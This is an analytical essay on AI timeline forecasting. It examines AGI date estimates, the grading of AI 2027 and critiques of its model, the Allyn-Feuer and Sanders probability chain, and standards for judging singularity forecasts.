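The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 for AGI applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, and the institute reports that the median expert gives that an 80 percent chance. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore closer to 40 percent than to 50. The institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their tasks, for at most five times the cost of a person. The question resolves when most panellists agree that such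 a system exists.

In 2025, 80,000 Hours reported that forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction website, had cut their average estimate of the wait for a general AI system from 50 years to five in four years. In July 2026 the site's forecast was October 2032, a little over six years away, so the rapid drop had stopped by then. The question's criteria include a robot that can assemble a complicated model car, so slow progress in robotics could delay the date even if AI research sped up.

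### *AI 2027* against events

*AI 2027* is the most detailed recent forecast of an intelligence explosion. Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project published it in April 2025 as a month-by-month story in which AI takes over programming early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. In early 2026, they graded its predictions for 2025.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) divides the actual speed of progress on each quantitative prediction by the speed in the scenario, and the overall result is about 65 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, the scenario had scores rising from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5 percent. The scenario also put the leading company three to nine months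 ahead of its rivals, while the graders put the real lead at two months at most.

Several choices affect the 65 percent. Seven of the 15 numbers concerned computing power, so the graders averaged by category to keep these from dominating. A plain average of all 15 gives 75 percent. Progress on METR's time horizon was 104 percent of the pace in one version of the graders' model but 66 percent of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error. Some claims have no grade. A reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* observed that nobody can score a statement that a model is aligned until something goes wrong.

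At 65 percent of the original pace, the jump from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At the start of the year, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming was late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put the effect of AI five months ahead of their scenario. All of them now expect an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows down.

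The first figure, 65 percent of the pace, combines many measures, while the second, five months ahead, is a single rough estimate for one company, so the change between them does not mean that any one score improved that much. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under half.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam interprets evidence from the same month very differently. He argues that tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that AI completes far shorter tasks in real work, according to records from inside OpenAI and Google. He says the length of the tasks OpenAI's systems could handle at an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* implies. He uses little data from Anthropic because it has not published comparable records,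 so he and METR may both be right about the companies they studied. Still, his figures are a reason not to treat a rising time horizon as proof that AI can do a researcher's job.

### Why a good short-range record is not enough

Some of Kokotajlo's influence comes from a 2021 forecast of what AI would be like up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recommended the new scenario by saying that he had got almost all of the earlier one right. The misses included a wave of AI-generated propaganda that never came and an AI that beat people at the game Diplomacy three years sooner than he expected. People also notice forecasters who succeed, even if they were only lucky. If 200 people had written such essays and each had a one in fifty chance of doing this well by luck, about four would have done so. Kokotajlo's forecast was detailed enough that luck is an unlikely explanation, and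 it is reasonable to take his views about the next few years of AI seriously.

Someone who expects automated research to set off an intelligence explosion and someone who expects it to run into bottlenecks could have made identical predictions about programming tests and revenue in 2025. They disagree about what happens after machines take over the research, and no forecaster has a record on that because it has never happened.

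The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions in the 2022 tournament with their estimates of the risks facing humanity by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others. Short-range accuracy therefore cannot settle which view of the long-range risks is right.

A long forecast can also fail because of one wrong number. In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra built a model of when AI would transform the world. A retrospective quoted by a reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* finds that she was close on company spending and the price of computing, but that she assumed algorithms would improve by about 30 percent a year when the actual figure was nearer 200 percent. Over five years, 30 percent a year compounds to less than a 4-fold improvement, while 200 percent a year compounds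 to a 243-fold improvement. Anyone who checked only her spending and price forecasts would have trusted her dates too much.

Some panels expected too little of AI on benchmarks, which is a good reason to suspect that their date of 2050 is too late. Their error is much weaker evidence of a singularity, since AI could reach the standard they predicted for that date years early and still improve no faster afterwards.

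## What a strong forecast must contain

Past forecasts often failed, or could not be judged, for reasons that had little to do with AI. Vinge gave no test for superhuman intelligence, and one badly wrong number made Cotra's dates unreliable. Chalmers set out what each side of the argument has to prove. Someone who forecasts that a singularity will actually happen has to prove more, because the forecast also includes claims about dates and what people will do.

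*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five well-known predictions and sets out methods for judging others. These methods deal mainly with definitions, hidden assumptions and uncertainty. A singularity forecast also needs an account of who will take each step and why.

### Terms and feasibility

A forecast needs terms that a stranger could apply and a criterion for deciding whether it came true. Without them, the forecaster and the critics can both claim to have been right. For example, Armstrong and colleagues mention a predicted AI "Omega point" in 2040, but readers can't use that prediction until they work out what would count as an Omega point. Making a claim checkable can also show how little it rules out. Bruce Edmonds argued from a mathematical result that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance.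 This would still allow a machine to outperform people in every situation that any person will ever meet.

For each technology, the forecaster should say which kind of feasibility they are claiming, from physical possibility to arrival by a given date, and give evidence for that claim. Otherwise, they may use a proof that brain emulation breaks no law of physics to support a prediction of when it will arrive.

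The evidence needed to support a date depends on what work remains. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish grind, where more labour and money will predictably finish the work, from insight, where somebody needs a new idea. Managers estimate grind quite well, at least for projects they aren't involved in. Insight is much harder to date, and their 2014 example was the Riemann Hypothesis. If the proof that Mowshowitz reported in November 2026 holds up, it supports their point, because nobody in 2014 had good grounds for predicting that a language model would help to find one twelve years later. A forecaster who expects superintelligence from more chips and data has to defend the claim that only grind remains.

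### Mechanism, motives and prevention

A strong forecast needs a growth mechanism that explains why progress should speed up and has parameters people can measure. Without one, a forecaster is only extrapolating from a past trend. Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing such an extrapolation by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. Hanson, for example, predicted another economic revolution from the timing of earlier ones, such as the agricultural and industrial revolutions. If Europe had had little coal, the industrial revolution might have come later, and the same method would then have given a different date. Moore's Law passes this test more easily because it is hard to think of a small accident that would have broken it, though it may have depended on a free market.

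Each step also needs an actor with a reason to take it. The claim "Machines will then design their successors" doesn't specify who pays for the chips, who lets the machines run, or what either gains. Authors may not notice such gaps, so Armstrong and colleagues allow critics to fill them in, provided the aim is to find the real disagreement. They do this for the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who used Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal systems to argue that AI is impossible. His argument assumes that a program resembles a system that instantly knows everything its rules imply, but a real program may be more like a person.

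Chalmers could set prevention aside by adding the condition "absent defeaters", but an unconditional forecast has to include it. If superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of arriving by some date without interference, and an effective ban has a 30 percent chance, the forecast should be 35 percent. Wars and shortages need probabilities too, because leaving them out treats their probability as zero.

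### Ranges, sensitivity and early signs

A single date hides the forecaster's uncertainty, and readers may not know whether it is the most likely year or the median. Suppose someone gives a 20 percent chance to 2027, 15 to 2028, 10 to 2029 and 5 to 2030, and spreads the other 50 thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2030. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), several newspapers confused the two when they covered *AI 2027*. They compared the authors' old most likely year with a newer median, which exaggerated how much the forecast had changed. The authors had never been confident of 2027. When they published the scenario, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

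The forecaster should also vary each assumption in turn and report how much the result changes. This would have shown Cotra's readers how much her result depended on her figure for algorithms.

Finally, a forecast should name early signs that would count against it. A sign is useful only if rival views predict different results for it, and so far they have not done so for revenue or programming tests. Cunningham and colleagues list better measures that companies could feasibly publish: how fast algorithms improve inside the company, how research spending is split among people, data, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of technical advances AI produces. If AI came to produce most of the advances but algorithms improved no faster than before, anyone expecting an explosion should become more doubtful.

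### Combining the probabilities

When a forecast needs several things to happen, its probability is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on:

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

If ten independent steps each have a 60 percent chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. But if success in the first three raises the chance of each of the other seven to 90 percent, the overall chance is 0.6³ × 0.9⁷, or about 10 percent, 17 times as high.

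Early success can raise the later probabilities because it is evidence about how hard the whole problem is. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be easy, with a 90 percent chance of success at every step, or hard, with a 30 percent chance. The forecaster would then give any single step a 60 percent chance. Multiplying ten of those chances together gives about 0.6 percent, but the forecaster's actual chance of passing all ten steps is about 17 percent, nearly all of it from the case where AI is easy.

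Long chains can push a probability too low in other ways. Some steps may be unnecessary because another route leads to the same outcome. People are also reluctant to write down numbers like 98 percent, so splitting a forecast into more steps lowers the result. If a forecaster splits a step with an 80 percent probability into four parts and cautiously gives each part 90 percent, the probability of the whole step falls to 66 percent. Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. In a well-known example from August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him an even chance at each, which comes to about 2 percent overall, and Trump won the nomination.

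A good story encourages the opposite mistake. Each event seems to follow naturally from the last, and readers forget to multiply at all.

### An estimate of less than 1 percent

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses this method to estimate, for a contest, the chance that by 2043 AI could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. The contest's judges put that chance between about 10 and 45 percent.

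| Step, assuming the earlier ones happen | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| People build good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI does not itself cause a delay | 90% |
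| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% |

The product is 0.4 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They say it could have misled them if they had overlooked parallel routes or ignored success in the earlier steps when setting probabilities. They think they avoided both mistakes, because their steps don't assume a particular kind of algorithm and their probabilities account for earlier success. For example, they assumed that a world close to such AI would build chip factories much faster than we do today, but would also face more danger of war and regulation.

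They deserve credit for making these adjustments, but the adjustments may still be too small. If people had found the algorithms, and AI learned faster than humans, the discoveries involved would probably also have made AI cheaper to run. How much cheaper is a matter of judgement, and it affects the largest obstacle in the table.

The table also shows which steps matter. The five steps about avoiding disruptions such as wars, bans and depressions multiply to 38 percent, so treating all five as certain would raise the total only to 1.1 percent. Raising the probability for running costs alone from 16 to 80 percent would bring the total to 2 percent. For the total to reach 10 percent, the steps would have to average about 79 percent.

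The 16 percent estimate depends on a guess about how much computing power AI needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their guess on the brain, which they estimated performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. Kokotajlo objected that their middle estimate of the cost of running such AI was eight to ten orders of magnitude above GPT-4's. If he is right, the main error is in one input, not in the multiplication. Nobody can confirm the forecast until 2043, though the arrival of such AI could prove it wrong sooner.

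The 0.4 percent forecast is also for a kind of AI that requires cheap robots and enough chips to replace workers everywhere. An intelligence explosion could begin without either, on expensive machines inside a few companies, so the forecast is not an estimate of the chance of a singularity.

### How the *AI 2027* model worked

AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* made the case for the scenario's early dates. It estimates when a leading company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. A separate forecast covers the progress from there to superintelligence.

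The simpler of its two methods extrapolates METR's time horizon at the 80 percent success rate. The modellers started from 15 minutes in early 2025 and a doubling time of about 4.5 months. Lifland put the horizon that would indicate a superhuman coder at 10 years, to allow for the limits of METR's tests, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic put it at 1.5 months. They gave roughly equal weight to steady doubling and to doublings that each take 10 percent less time than the one before, and a small weight to slowing growth.

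At 2,000 working hours a year, those inputs give the following times, before any other adjustment.

| Pattern of growth | Time to a horizon of 1.5 months | Time to a horizon of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 months | 73 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 29 months | 37 months |

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, raising the threshold 80-fold adds only eight months. The doubling times form a series, 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + …, which adds up to 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. The horizon becomes infinite at 45 months, so no threshold could take longer to reach.

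The model then adds time for the AI to become cheap and subtracts time because AI speeds up research along the way. In Lifland's version, research starts at about 1.1 times its normal speed and reaches 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrives. The program repeats the calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs to produce a range of dates.

The modellers preferred their other method. It starts with the date when AI is predicted to match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and adds time for differences between the test and a real job, such as the much larger programs in real work. Lifland's middle estimates were 2027 and 2028, depending on the method. With inputs from the forecasting company FutureSearch, the model gave 2032.

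### The criticism and the reply

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the computational physicist titotal (2025) examined the code and concluded that the accelerating curve determined too much of the result. The modellers treated the 10 percent as certain and gave little reason for choosing it. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026.

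Lifland and his colleagues replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* that if AI could manage only nanosecond tasks, its horizon would also be doubling more slowly, so a fair test has to change both inputs. This is a good answer to the nanosecond example, but it doesn't justify the choice of 10 percent.

They expected acceleration mainly because a machine better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. The horizon can reach infinity by a finite date only if its doublings get shorter. They also argued that very long tasks draw on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so a system with these skills can move quickly from long tasks to longer ones. The critique questions whether horizons should become infinite at all. It calculates that AI following the curve would eventually go from tasks of 1,000 work-years to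 tasks of 10,000 in about five weeks, with no significant change in staff or computing power to explain it.

The argument about infinity supports acceleration at some stage, but not from 15 minutes onward. Lifland tested this by estimating how hard each doubling would be, then checking his estimates against the curve. They implied that the curve was too aggressive for short tasks. He found no better curve of similar simplicity, so he kept it for the next model and reduced the 10 percent to 8 percent. He still thought the original model should have given acceleration more weight.

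The critique also included a backwards run of the model, in which the equation implied that by 2025 AI had sped up progress since 2022 far more than Jurkovic believed. The modellers traced this to a programming error. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the program had research running at 3.06 times normal speed, when Lifland had intended 1.87. Correcting the error moved the median by about nine months. Together with other corrections, several prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, it moved Lifland's median under the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 percent to 30 percent.

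In the preferred method, the modellers fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores but then entered their own dates into the simulation. They defended adjusting a curve by judgement, but agreed they should have explained it more clearly. They also admitted that a graph they had shared widely didn't represent the model's typical output.

More data may show which curve is right, but titotal had only 11 points and drew six curves that arguably fit them. The curves' dates for the superhuman coder range from mid-2026 to never. In the two fastest, one of them based on Jurkovic's middle inputs, the horizon passes 1.5 months by mid-2026. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview that spring was 3.1 hours, so both were much too fast. But growth from 15 minutes to 3.1 hours in a little over a year means the horizon doubled about every four months, much faster than the seven-month doubling METR had found for 2019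 to 2025. METR had changed its set of tasks in between, so the comparison is rough.

Other readers disagreed about how much the faults mattered. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the criticism but objects that it sometimes demands too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* praises the critique and reports that its author had already set the chance of accelerating growth to about zero when trying out the code, because the curve looked suspicious. One advantage of publishing a model is that readers can replace assumptions they reject.

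The modellers argued that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone who ignores AI when deciding whether to go to law school is still making an implicit guess about it. They thought a flawed model combined with intuition was better than intuition alone. This is true if readers know how much of the result is intuition, but a precise-looking model can make a guess seem better supported than it is. Lifland acknowledged that the forecast's many freely chosen inputs were a reason to distrust it, and that he had probably fitted some of them to his existing beliefs without meaning to.

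*AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model it replaced, largely because it assumed smaller gains from AI before that point. The 2026 updates, the latest in November, moved the forecasts earlier again. Forecasts should change in response to evidence, but shifts of several years within 19 months are a reason to pay more attention to the range than to the median.

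### Three forecasts compared

The table applies the same standards to Vinge's 1993 essay, the original *AI 2027* timelines model, and the analysis by Cunningham and colleagues, with its 15 percent threshold and 9 percent estimate.

| Standard | Vinge | *AI 2027* model | Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms and criterion | Gives dates; silent on a test for "superhuman" | Defines a superhuman coder, though outsiders may struggle to verify one | Define self-sustaining acceleration; give no date |
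| Feasibility | Argues from hardware; assumes software will follow | Assumes present methods can produce a superhuman coder | Argue about feedback in research; silent on superintelligence |
| Growth mechanism | Argues by analogy with evolution; silent on parameters | Argues for acceleration; assumes its exact shape | Argue from a model with measurable elasticities |
| Actors and motives | Argues that competition will drive progress | Assumes companies keep going | Model the return from sales to investment; assume companies act on it |
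| Obstacles and prevention | Argues that bans will fail; silent on probabilities | Adjusts for world events by unexplained judgement | Argue about bottlenecks; mention regulation without a probability |
| Range | 2005 to 2030, with no probability attached | Full range of dates | Central figures, with warnings about uncertainty |
| Sensitivity | Mentions rival hardware estimates | Little at first; more in later versions | Compare several models and sources of data |
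| Early signs | Says a levelling-off of hardware would count against him | Progress on METR's tests | List the data companies should publish |

Vinge makes the clearest case about motives and the weakest about growth. Cunningham and colleagues do the reverse. They distinguish AI that *could* replace researchers from AI that companies use to replace them, and note that regulation or slow adoption could keep companies from using capable AI this way, but they don't estimate how likely that is. Of the three, only the *AI 2027* model turns its assumptions into probabilities for particular years, which is also why critics could find so many faults in it.

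None of the three estimates the probability of deliberate prevention. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 30 percent chance that regulation derails progress and a 10 percent chance that AI itself causes a delay, for instance by warning people to slow down. These numbers are guesses, but readers can dispute them because they are explicit.

### What nobody can measure

One objection to such standards is that they favour whatever people can count, so a forecaster could meet them all while measuring the wrong thing. METR can time a programmer on a well-specified task, so time horizons appear in every model, but modellers tend to leave out scientific taste and political will. A commenter on titotal's critique pointed out that tasks such as writing or graphic design would give a very different curve.

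The history of AI forecasting offers some support for this objection. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, had many marks of a reliable prediction. Leading experts with practical experience of computers wrote it, and they divided the problem into parts. But they expected ten people to make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as language and abstraction, which turned out to be far harder than they thought. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI and offered no model, compared the field to alchemy, predicted that its optimism would fade, and argued that computers would struggle with ambiguity and context. Armstrong and colleagues call his predictions "astoundingly prescient".

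Dreyfus measured nothing, but his criticisms were specific enough for people to check later. The standards ask forecasters to state their assumptions and how likely those assumptions are, which they can do for political will as well as for processor speed. They should label probabilities based on judgement so that nobody mistakes them for data. The Dartmouth proposal could have met this requirement too. Armstrong and colleagues thought it needed only more humility and an admission that some of the tasks might prove much harder than others.
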